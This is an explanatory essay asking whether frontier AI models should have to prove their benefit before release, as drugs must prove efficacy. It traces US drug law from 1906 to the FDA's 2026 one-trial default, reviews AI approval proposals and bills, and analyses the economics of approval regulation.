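# Should frontier AI have to prove its benefit before release, as drugs must prove efficacy?

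## What drug law requires and what has been proposed for AI

Since 1962, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it in the United States. No such duty applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks its developer did not list in advance, such as drafting contracts, writing software and helping children with homework. The developer may release the model without evidence that it does any of these tasks well or that anyone benefits.

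A proof-of-benefit rule would bar release until the developer had shown a defined benefit. It is one form of approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can forbid release based on the results. Approval regulation can also require proof of safety alone, which is all that most people who call for an "FDA for AI" want. A model could meet either requirement and fail the other. US drug law required only proof of safety for twenty-four years before Congress added efficacy, and the reasons for the addition bear on whether an efficacy requirement suits AI.

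### From honest labels to proof of efficacy

The first federal drug statute, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, did not require drugs to be tested before sale. It set penalties for adulterated and misbranded products and required makers to list certain dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on the label. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history published by the FDA, shows how little the act did about drugs that had no effect. In a 1911 case about a product labelled Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court held that the act covered false statements about a drug's contents but not false promises of a cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false therapeutic claims, but only where the seller intended to defraud.

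Intent turned out to be very hard to prove. In the mid-1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and horsetail, which some diabetics were taking in place of insulin. The maker produced letters of thanks from customers. Officials matched some of those letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on the market until Congress replaced the law.

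In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze, and sold the liquid without testing it on animals or people. It killed more than 100. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on the label implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress then replaced the earlier law with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to submit evidence of safety before marketing a drug. The agency had 60 days to respond, which it could extend to 180. If it did not respond in that time, the company could sell the drug.

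The 1938 act did not generally require that a drug work. But according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of historical posters, officials expected proof of efficacy for drugs that treated deadly conditions when an effective treatment already existed. They reasoned that a worthless drug is unsafe if it displaces a proven one. By the same reasoning, a safety rule could require proof of benefit for a chatbot that people consult in place of a doctor.

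The full efficacy requirement grew out of an argument about prices. In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry's profits, and the companies defended themselves by pointing to the cost of their research, which drew attention to the research itself. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled "a bunch of testimonials", as quoted by Junod. He said a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians and get back letters reporting that eight patients had all got along fine. The clinical pharmacologist Louis Lasagna testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". A former medical director at the drug company Squibb acknowledged to the senators that research produces many failures, but objected that the companies "market so many of their failures".

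Reform then stalled until the thalidomide disaster. In 1961, foreign health officials linked the sedative, then on sale in more than 40 countries, to severe birth defects. Its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, had applied for FDA approval in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin and data on long-term toxicity were missing. Merrell had meanwhile distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients, and the FDA counts 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. Kelsey remembered that years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away", and the Kefauver-Harris amendments became law in October 1962.

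An efficacy test would not have stopped thalidomide, which put people to sleep and which doctors found useful for morning sickness. Kelsey had kept it off the American market using the safety test of 1938. The disaster exposed loose control over experimental drugs, which the amendments addressed separately by requiring informed consent and closer supervision of trials. The efficacy clause responded to Kefauver's evidence about worthless products, though the disaster gave the bill the support it needed to pass. (His price controls, the bill's original purpose, were dropped.) Anyone who cites thalidomide as a reason for an FDA for AI is therefore arguing for proof of safety. The case for proof of benefit has to rest on examples closer to Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy.

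In August 1962, Senate Judiciary Committee chair James Eastland told the Senate that one of the main features of that year's drug amendments was a requirement to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before it reaches the market, according to a court opinion reproduced by Justia. The amendments also required the FDA to actively approve each drug, where previously a drug was approved by default if the agency did not act. Economists have argued ever since about how many useful drugs the new requirements have kept off the market.

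### What "substantial evidence" means

Under the amended law, the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of its effect. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, defines the term as "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Qualified experts must conduct these investigations, and the results must allow such experts to conclude fairly that the drug will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have" when used as its proposed labeling directs.

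The word "purports" means that the agency judges a drug against the maker's own claim, for the use the maker names. If a company says that its pill lowers blood pressure in adults with hypertension, it has to show that the pill does so in those adults. It does not have to show that the pill works in children or treats migraine. Doctors may still prescribe it in those cases, a practice known as off-label use, but the agency has not assessed those uses.

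Junod is explicit that Congress did not require a new drug to be better than existing ones, and that it set the bar for proof fairly low, passing over stronger legal phrases such as "preponderance of evidence". The strength of the rule came from a late compromise about method, after which the letter about eight happy patients no longer counted as proof. Witnesses had told Congress that a well-controlled study needs at least a control group, random allocation of patients, and standard criteria for judging whether the treatment worked.

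The statute uses "effectiveness" where most people say "efficacy". In its guidance to companies, the FDA uses "efficacy" for what a controlled trial finds and "effectiveness" for the regulatory sense, but in ordinary discussion "efficacy" covers both. The meaning of "safe" matters more. In practice, it means safe enough given the drug's benefit, so nobody can apply the standard without some measure of that benefit. Many cancer drugs are poisonous, for example, but the FDA approves them because the cancer they hold back is worse. The statute requires the agency to weigh benefits against risks using a structured framework, although the framework does not change the criteria for approval.

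### Trial phases and the one-trial default

Regulations issued in 1963 set out the sequence of trials that companies still follow. Companies first test the drug in animals, and can begin human testing only if the agency allows it. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so researchers can learn how the body handles it and what dose is tolerable. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients with the condition, usually no more than a few hundred, and gives a first indication of whether it works. Phase 3 enrols hundreds or thousands of patients in controlled comparisons. The pivotal trial, the controlled study on which approval mainly rests, is normally a phase 3 trial.

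For decades the FDA expected two pivotal trials. The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and regulations of 1970 required positive results from at least two studies before the maker of an older drug could get a hearing to contest its withdrawal. Since 1997 the law has also allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease or a well-understood biological mechanism. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would by default ask for one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for biological products.

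Their article concedes the statistical case for two trials. By the usual convention, a trial of an inert drug has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly favouring it, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two trials both wrongly favour it is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

How much a second trial matters depends on how many of the drugs that enter pivotal trials work. Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. Requiring one trial for each drug leads to the approval of 90 working drugs and about 22 ineffective ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs are ineffective. Requiring two leads to the approval of 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one ineffective drug, but nine more working drugs are rejected. If half of the candidates work instead, requiring one trial leads to the approval of 450 working drugs and about 12 ineffective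 ones, under 3 percent of the total. Prasad and Makary in effect assume that modern drug development is closer to this last case, because laboratories now understand a drug's mechanism before the large trial begins. They add that a pivotal study costs between $30 million and $150 million. They reserve the right to ask for a second one where the mechanism is vague or where the trial measured only a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, in place of the outcome that patients care about.

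The FDA followed with revised draft guidance in June 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), one trial may suffice, but it must supply most of the evidence. It should enrol a broad population at several sites, compare the drug with the current standard of care, and measure a clinically important outcome. The draft also makes the statistical threshold depend on how likely it was before the trial that the drug would work. Where that likelihood is low, the usual threshold of 2.5 percent may be too lax, as the arithmetic above shows. The agency took comments until 22 September.

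Former officials objected more to how the change was made than to the change itself. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and on what data, and called it dangerous for a two-page editorial to change the whole review process. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer work, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the listed safeguards reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) supports Califf's point. It reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. An AI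 rule modelled on current drug practice would therefore require less evidence than the two-trial standard many people still have in mind, but far more than developers must now supply.

### What the AI proposals ask developers to prove

Most proposals to treat AI like a drug ask for proof of safety. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, raised the idea in May 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, took it up on a podcast in October, and Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported it as a call for an FDA-style approval system. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, gives his argument in more detail. Hinton points out that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes work costing something like a billion dollars, and he thinks AI companies should face at least that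 much. He also guesses that only a year or two remains before matters get far worse, since people already use AI to improve AI.

This proposal would move the burden of proof from the public to developers, who now release first and fix problems later. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a second Chinese report, traces the idea to a closed briefing for US senators and stresses that a company should not be both player and referee. According to the same report, Hinton says AI's value in science, medicine and education is already too great for anyone to stop it. For someone who holds that view, proving benefit would be a formality, and the only open question would be whether a system is dangerous.

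Hinton's analogy is looser than it looks, though, because it takes AI's benefits for granted. The billion dollars that a drug company spends pays for evidence of efficacy as well as safety, and the FDA considers the two together. To decide whether a model's risks were acceptable, a regulator would also need to know how people benefited from it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, proposed in 2023 that developers make a case that benefits outweigh risks before a wide release. Under this test, the required benefit rises with the risk. A model with trivial risks would need almost no proven benefit, while one that might help someone build a weapon would need a great deal. Drug law is stricter about low-risk products, since even a perfectly safe pill must be shown to work.

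The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has made the clearest request for evidence of efficacy. In a 2024 study of the FDA as a model for AI, it argued that AI policy has concentrated on risk and hardly examined whether the systems work. If regulators have to decide whether benefits outweigh harms, the institute argues, they need clear evidence of specific benefits, and that evidence is missing. It wants regulators to require developers to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses and what benefits it offers. It also wants regulators to count benefits to society and not to accept profit or growth as a sufficient measure.

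In its analysis of the FDA's separate functions, the AI Now Institute contrasts proof of efficacy with red teaming, the practice of hiring people to attack a model in search of weaknesses. Red teaming looks only for vulnerabilities, the institute notes, and companies choose the methods and measures themselves. A model could pass red teaming and still do its job badly. The institute suspects that its own remedy, FDA-style review, suits finished applications better than the models underneath them, because makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to test and nobody knows the full range of uses in advance.

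In a 2024 article on licensing high-risk AI, the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose "ex ante justification". Before deploying a system, a developer would have to show that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Accuracy is close to efficacy, because an inaccurate hiring tool does not do what its maker says it does. But an accurate and lawful system could meet all five requirements without making anyone better off, so the proposal is mainly a requirement for quality and safety.

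### Where US federal policy stands

Federal policy has so far addressed only AI's dangers, and until recently only through voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. It emphasizes models with strong hacking abilities, which national security agencies would see early. Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The administration finished its voluntary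 testing framework in August and kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

The position hardened in the autumn, at least in practice. On 29 September the White House announced a further order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented this as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By early December, however, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

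That bill is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would create a full licensing regime for advanced models. Two others are before Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. An earlier Senate draft, described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), combined a similar power with a legal duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in force. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these bills would test models for danger, so a harmless model would pass even if it were useless.

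### Four versions of a proof-of-benefit rule

"Prove that it is beneficial" can mean at least four things, and some would cost a developer far more than others. For example, a company might sell a general-purpose model to secondary schools as a mathematics tutor.

The weakest version is a *claims rule*, which requires the developer to have evidence for any benefit it advertises. If a company advertises that pupils gain half a grade in a term, it needs a study showing that gain. If it advertises only "a smarter way to learn", it probably needs no evidence. The United States already has something close to this for products in general. The AI Now Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can ask AI companies to substantiate public claims about their products' capabilities. That power does not delay a release, and a company can avoid it by keeping its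 claims vague.

Drug law follows a *use rule*, which requires the developer to show that the product works for each stated use. Under this rule, a company selling an AI tutor would name a use, such as algebra practice for pupils aged 14 to 16, and run a controlled study in which pupils with the tutor learned more algebra than pupils without it. The company could not avoid the requirement by being vague, because a product with no stated use could not go on sale. But once the tutor was approved for algebra practice, customers might use the same model for legal advice or writing software. Nearly all uses of a general-purpose model would be off-label, meaning outside the uses for which it was approved.

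A *comparative rule* requires the developer to show that the system does better than what users already have. Pupils with the new tutor would have to outperform pupils who use a textbook, an extra hour with a human teacher or last year's model. Congress left this condition out in 1962, and it would be hard to meet in a field where each release improves a little on the one before. A cheaper tutor that taught as well as its predecessor would fail unless the rule counted price as a benefit.

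The strongest version is a *social rule*, under which total gains must exceed total harms, including harms to people who do not use the system. The company would have to weigh the tutor's effect on algebra alongside its other effects, including harm to classmates who lose out when others hand in machine-written homework. Since the underlying model can do much else, the company would also have to count harm to people defrauded with its help. The AI Now Institute explains why somebody might want such a demanding test. Employers, banks and police forces often use AI on other people, so the user's satisfaction reveals little about how those people are affected. By contrast, a patient who takes a drug usually experiences both its benefit and its side effects. The statute's grounds for refusing a drug accordingly concern how it performs under its labelled conditions of use and include no general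 account of its effects on everyone else.

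## What economic theory says a proof-of-benefit rule does

All four versions of the rule take time and money, so the case for any of them has to start from a problem that markets don't solve on their own. Economists have described several such problems, and a proof-of-benefit rule corrects some directly but does little about others. AI also resembles drugs much more in some respects than in others.

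### When buyers cannot judge what they bought

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can destroy a market, using second-hand cars as his example. The same could happen to AI tutors. Suppose half the tutors on sale are worth $100 a year to a family and the other half are worthless, and families cannot tell which kind they have even after a year of use. A family will pay at most $50, the average value. If a good tutor costs $60 a year to run and a worthless one costs $10, the makers of good tutors lose money and withdraw. Families eventually realise that only worthless tutors remain, and stop buying.

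A reliable test would revive this market. Families would pay up to $100 for a tutor that had passed, leaving a gain of $40 for the family and the maker to share. With 100,000 customers the gain is $4 million a year, so the test is worth having only if it costs no more than that. The legal scholar Ariel Katz applied this reasoning to drugs, arguing that proof of efficacy helps makers of good medicines sell them. In 2010 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, built a related model with Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff. In their model, an approval requirement can raise consumption by giving buyers confidence.

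The argument fits some uses of AI better than others. A programmer can run the code a model writes and see whether it works, though code that runs correctly may still contain a security hole. Someone who asks about a rash may recover whatever the model advised, so recovery doesn't show that the advice helped. Patients can also credit a treatment that isn't working, as Banbar's customers did when they wrote letters of thanks while their diabetes advanced. Tutoring is hard to judge because a pupil can't know how he would have done without the tutor, and software that does his homework may feel more helpful than software that makes him think.

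The buyer matters as well as the use. A hospital chain can run its own comparison before it signs a contract, but a parent cannot. An AI provider can also alter its product after the sale, a risk that patients do not face with drugs. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) cites recent work on contracts that would protect customers from a provider that secretly downgrades its model.

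Hidden quality is a better reason to produce and publish evidence than to ban products that lack it. If families trusted a voluntary certificate, good tutors would obtain one and families would avoid the rest without a ban. A ban does more only if buyers would ignore the certificate or could not understand it. General-purpose models have found many paying customers without any official test, so the market collapse that is the extreme outcome in Akerlof's argument has not occurred. This suggests that most buyers can judge enough of what they get to sustain the market, though it does not show that the models work for every purpose, since the ineffective drug Banbar also sold. On this argument, a rule for specific uses, such as medical advice or tutoring, makes more sense than a test of the whole model.

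### False approvals and false rejections

Any test produces some false approvals, which let useless or harmful products through, and some false rejections, which keep out or delay useful ones. With a trial of fixed size, a regulator can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

Critics of the FDA say that its officials reject and delay too many drugs because they are blamed for wrong approvals but almost never for wrong refusals. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, quotes former commissioner Alexander Schmidt as saying that the agency could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, also by critics of the agency, uses the 1976 swine flu vaccine as an example of officials being blamed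 for an approval. The vaccine temporarily paralysed a small number of patients, and the press and Congress attacked both its developers and the officials who had allowed it onto the market.

But the vaccine prevented influenza, and officials were blamed for a side effect, which is a failure of safety. When an approved product merely does nothing, its victims are nearly as hard to identify as the victims of delay, because nobody knows which of them a better product would have helped. The bias the critics describe should therefore be weaker when a regulator judges benefit than when it judges danger. Regulators can also face pressure to approve. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter describes how investors, financial analysts and patient groups weigh in as a review deadline approaches. An AI regulator would also hear from investors, and from customers waiting for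 the next model.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that no single threshold for the chance of approving an ineffective drug, including the usual 2.5 percent, can be right for every disease. They used US data on the burden of each disease to estimate how much it harms patients to approve an ineffective drug or reject an effective one, assigned a prior probability that the drug works, and calculated the threshold that minimises expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than current practice.

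The answers differ so much because they depend on how much good a working drug does relative to the harm a useless one does. As a rough calculation, take a trial just large enough to detect a working drug 80 percent of the time at the 2.5 percent threshold. If the regulator loosens the threshold to 25 percent, the same trial detects about 98 percent of working drugs. Out of 100 working and 100 useless candidates, the change lets through about 18 more that work and 22 or 23 more that do not. It is worthwhile if each working drug does at least 1.2 times as much good as each useless one does harm. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) takes ratios of ten for a severe disease and four-sevenths for a mild one from Isakov and colleagues. With those ratios, the looser threshold is easily justified for the severe disease but plainly wrong for the mild one.

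*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives intermediate figures of 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It also argues that a trial should be larger when its result will affect more patients. By that reasoning, a popular AI model would need a very large trial.

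For AI, the counterpart of a disease's severity is how badly people need help and what alternatives they have. A chatbot that gives medical advice should face a looser threshold when its users cannot reach a doctor than when they would otherwise see one. A general-purpose model serves both groups, along with people who just want help editing an email, so one threshold for the whole model would be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

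Bates and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. Isakov and colleagues treat the supply of candidate drugs as fixed, but companies decide which drugs to test based partly on how hard the test is.

### Gambling on a useless product

Carpenter and Ting (2007) pointed out that a regulator's error rate depends on what firms submit, and that firms decide what to submit based on how they expect the regulator to respond, so a lenient test attracts weak products. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, adds that the supply of weak products is nearly unlimited. Anyone could propose thousands of educational reforms they know have no merit, and a few would pass a statistical test by luck.

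Tetenov imagines a company that knows its product is useless and must decide whether to pay for a trial anyway. The trial costs C, the product passes by luck with probability p, and approval would bring a profit of B. The company stays away if

p × B < C.

So the regulator can deter every such company by keeping p below C ÷ B. This gives the regulator a reason to hold false approvals under a fixed limit, a practice that statisticians have otherwise found hard to justify. The limit should be stricter where trials are cheap or profits are large.

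If a trial costs $50 million and a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, the trial is worth running on average only when the profit from approval would exceed $50 million ÷ 0.025, or $2 billion. The table shows the same calculation for two drug trials, and for AI trials at an assumed cost of $5 million each.

| What the regulator requires | Cost to the company | Chance that a useless product passes | Profit above which the gamble pays |
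|---|---|---|---|
| One drug trial | $50 million | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Two drug trials, run together | $100 million | 0.0625% | $160 billion |
| Two drug trials, the second only if the first succeeds | $51.25 million on average | 0.0625% | $82 billion |
| One AI trial | $5 million | 2.5% | $200 million |
| Two AI trials, run together | $10 million | 0.0625% | $16 billion |

By this measure, the FDA's 2026 switch to a one-trial default cut the break-even profit by a factor of 80 for a company that would have run two trials at the same time. The confirmatory evidence the agency still asks for should restore some of the deterrent.

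Bates and colleagues make a similar calculation, assuming that both trials cost $50 million in total. Under the two-trial standard, a company testing a placebo would need a profit of about $80 billion from approval to make the trials worthwhile. If success in either trial were enough, it would need about $1 billion. They regard that rule as looser than normal FDA practice, but note that the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial succeeded and another failed. In an earlier paper, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov concluded that a looser standard would be enough. He calculated that for an average late-stage drug trial, the regulator could let useless drugs pass about 15 percent of the time and still deter companies from testing them. The two results differ mainly because Bates and colleagues looked at unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable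 drugs.

Frontier AI looks more like the unusual case. A controlled study of a tutor or a writing assistant needs no hospitals and may finish within months, while a successful model can earn a great deal. If a company expected $20 billion in profit from approval and the trial cost $5 million, the regulator would have to keep the chance that an ineffective model passes by luck below 1 in 4,000. This is feasible because a trial with that threshold needs only about two to two and a half times as many participants as one with a 2.5 percent threshold to detect the same effect equally often, and an AI company can often recruit them from its existing users.

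How much a company gains from approval also depends on how the rule treats untested uses. If a use rule let a company sell a model for any purpose after proving its benefit in one use, all of the model's revenue would depend on that approval, and the company would pick the use whose benefit was easiest to prove. If approval covered only the tested use, only the revenue from that use would be at stake.

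A company could also test many uses at once and keep whichever ones pass. With 40 independent tests at the 2.5 percent threshold, a model that helped with none of the 40 uses would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the right correction depends on what the extra tests cost. If every added test costs as much as the first, the expense is enough of a deterrent that the regulator need not tighten the threshold. If nearly all the cost is fixed, the regulator should divide the 2.5 percent among the tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0625 percent for each of the 40. Adding another set of questions to an AI study costs very little, so a general-purpose model would need close to the full correction.

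A regulator could release the reward in stages rather than in one large decision. Chugg and colleagues extend the screening rule to trials in which evidence builds up over time and the company may stop whenever it likes. The regulator sets milestones of evidence and attaches a permitted profit to each. It multiplies each profit by the greatest chance that a useless product ever reaches that milestone, and keeps the sum of the results at or below the cost of the trial. For a $50 million trial, it could permit $250 million at a milestone that a useless product reaches at most one time in ten, and a further $25 billion at one that it reaches at most one time in a thousand. A company with a useless product could then expect at most $25 million from each milestone, which together would only cover the cost of the trial. The FDA does not cap profits, and an AI regulator might find it easier to cap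 the number of customers at each stage.

This argument assumes that a company knows its product is useless, but a frontier model plainly does many things. The gamble is more realistic for a particular claim. For example, a company's own data might suggest that pupils who use its tutor learn no more than other pupils, and the company might run a trial anyway in the hope of a lucky result. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know for certain that a drug is worthless, and that lawsuits, damaged reputations and sceptical insurers also discourage bluffing. Families who buy a tutor have no insurer to refuse payment on their behalf. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug company has a strong reason to behave well if it expects to bring many more products to the same regulator. The same should be true of AI developers, since they release new models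 often.

### Who pays for evidence

A good trial helps people who did not pay for it. If one company shows that an AI tutor helps students learn algebra, schools learn what to buy and rivals learn that the approach works. Suppose the trial costs $5 million and its result is worth $20 million to everyone combined, but only $3 million to the company. The company will not run the trial, and it has even less reason to if it suspects that the result will be disappointing.

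A regulator with a veto can change that calculation. Carpenter and Ezell argue that firms test more under approval regulation because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself. Carpenter adds in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that whether the extra testing is a good thing depends partly on how far its results are a public good. Drug companies' behavior after approval fits this account. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Some of the remaining studies may have been slow, but the companies no longer needed them to sell the drugs.

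The argument is weaker for AI in one respect. Results about a drug accumulate because every patient takes the same molecule. But developers and their customers keep modifying AI systems, by further training or by connecting them to other software, and Carpenter and Ezell note that this makes it hard to pool data across versions. A trial of an AI tutor might be worth $20 million if the tutor stayed on sale for ten years, but a small fraction of that if the company replaced the underlying model in six months. More general results, such as whether pupils learn more when a tutor withholds the answer, keep their value, but a developer has little reason to pay for them.

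A government could also get the evidence by funding trials itself, as it funds much other research, or by requiring companies to test their products and publish the results, without taking the power to block a release. Either approach would supply the missing information while people went on using the product. A veto stops companies from putting off the tests, but it makes everyone wait for the product until the tests are done.

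### Harm to people who do not use the product

Proof that a product benefits its users does not rule out harm to others. Suppose a model that writes persuasive letters is worth $100 to each user but costs other people an average of $150 per user, because some users are swindlers. The results of a perfectly run trial comparing people who have the model with people who do not would show the $100 benefit and support approval. They would not include the $150 loss, because the victims would be in neither group.

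A proof-of-benefit test could favour the more harmful product. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that the damage a new technology can do is proportional to its productivity. They give the example of AI disinformation, which does more harm when the AI writes better. If they are right, a rule that admits only models better than their predecessors would admit the more dangerous ones.

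When a regulator can measure a risk to outsiders, taxing the harm, requiring safeguards or setting a limit is better than requiring proof of benefit. Drug regulators can often measure the risks. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which doctors have studied for decades and can assign good probabilities to. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do this for the harms of frontier AI, and some of those harms may be ones nobody has imagined.

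The size of a model's proven benefit affects how sure a regulator needs to be that the model is safe before allowing its release. Suppose a model might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, and nobody knows how likely that is. If the model's proven benefit is $10 billion, releasing it is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 percent. If the proven benefit is only $100 million, the chance has to be below 1 in 10,000. A regulator that can't estimate the probability may still be fairly confident that it is under 1 percent, but not at all confident that it is under 1 in 10,000. This method is open to abuse, since anyone can justify a ban by imagining a large enough disaster. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the most restrictive rule merely because someone can describe an apocalyptic scenario.

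Irreversible damage adds a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. They suggest secondary schools as an example, since it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots from pupils even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Every year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely to be coming at all. A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds

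(chance that disaster strikes this year) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (all that it would then lose).

In their numerical example the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, the expected wait is 20 years, so the chance of it striking in the first year is about 1 percent. Half the sectors that have adopted could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 quiet years the probability of an eventual disaster has fallen to about 8 percent. With the old technology growing at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, it is best for society to take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The faster technology has more to offer, but its potential damage grows faster too, and the most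 dangerous sectors should therefore wait longer for it. (The safest sectors should adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, on the same formula.)

These figures depend heavily on the expected wait for a disaster. If it were two years instead of 20, the formula would give full adoption in about 12 years at the slower growth rate. The figures also hold only if the damage is at least as large as the technology's output. In sectors where the potential damage is small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption, so a regulator needs to know roughly how large the benefit is to tell which case applies.

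In this model, unregulated companies would move too fast because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies are a tax on use that varies by sector, or a temporary ban in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm. Neither requires proof of benefit. Both are designed for a case where the benefit is known, and they slow or stop use while information about the harm arrives. A proof-of-benefit rule would also delay useful tools, but the delay would last as long as the trial, whether the sector was harmless or dangerous.

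Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few people use the technology. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, and that early adoption in a few sectors might teach people something they could not learn by waiting. In the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that fear of irreversible harm calls for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. A pre-release trial is one such experiment, provided that researchers follow the people around the users as well as the users. A trial of an AI tutor could record what happens to classmates who do not have it. A trial that detected a rise in fraud across a whole country would be much harder to design, because that harm might not appear until millions of people had the model.

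## What the 1962 efficacy rule did to drug innovation and its cost

The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and economists have tried since the early 1970s to work out how much of the fall the law caused. They usually count new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody has marketed before. This excludes new dosage forms, brand names and mixtures of old compounds. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), counted these drugs over five-year periods and measured the share of prescription drug sales that went to each period's new entities. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), counted the companies that introduced them.

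| Period | New chemical entities | Companies introducing at least one | Share of drug sales won by the new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 51 | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 34 | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 23 | 5.5% |

Costs rose over the same years. L. H. Sarett estimated that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. More candidates were failing, which raised the cost of each success. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human tests reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Innovation also became concentrated in large companies. The four biggest companies' share of new-drug output, weighted by early sales, rose from 24 percent in 1957–61 to almost 49 percent in 1967–71, although their share of all drug sales hardly changed.

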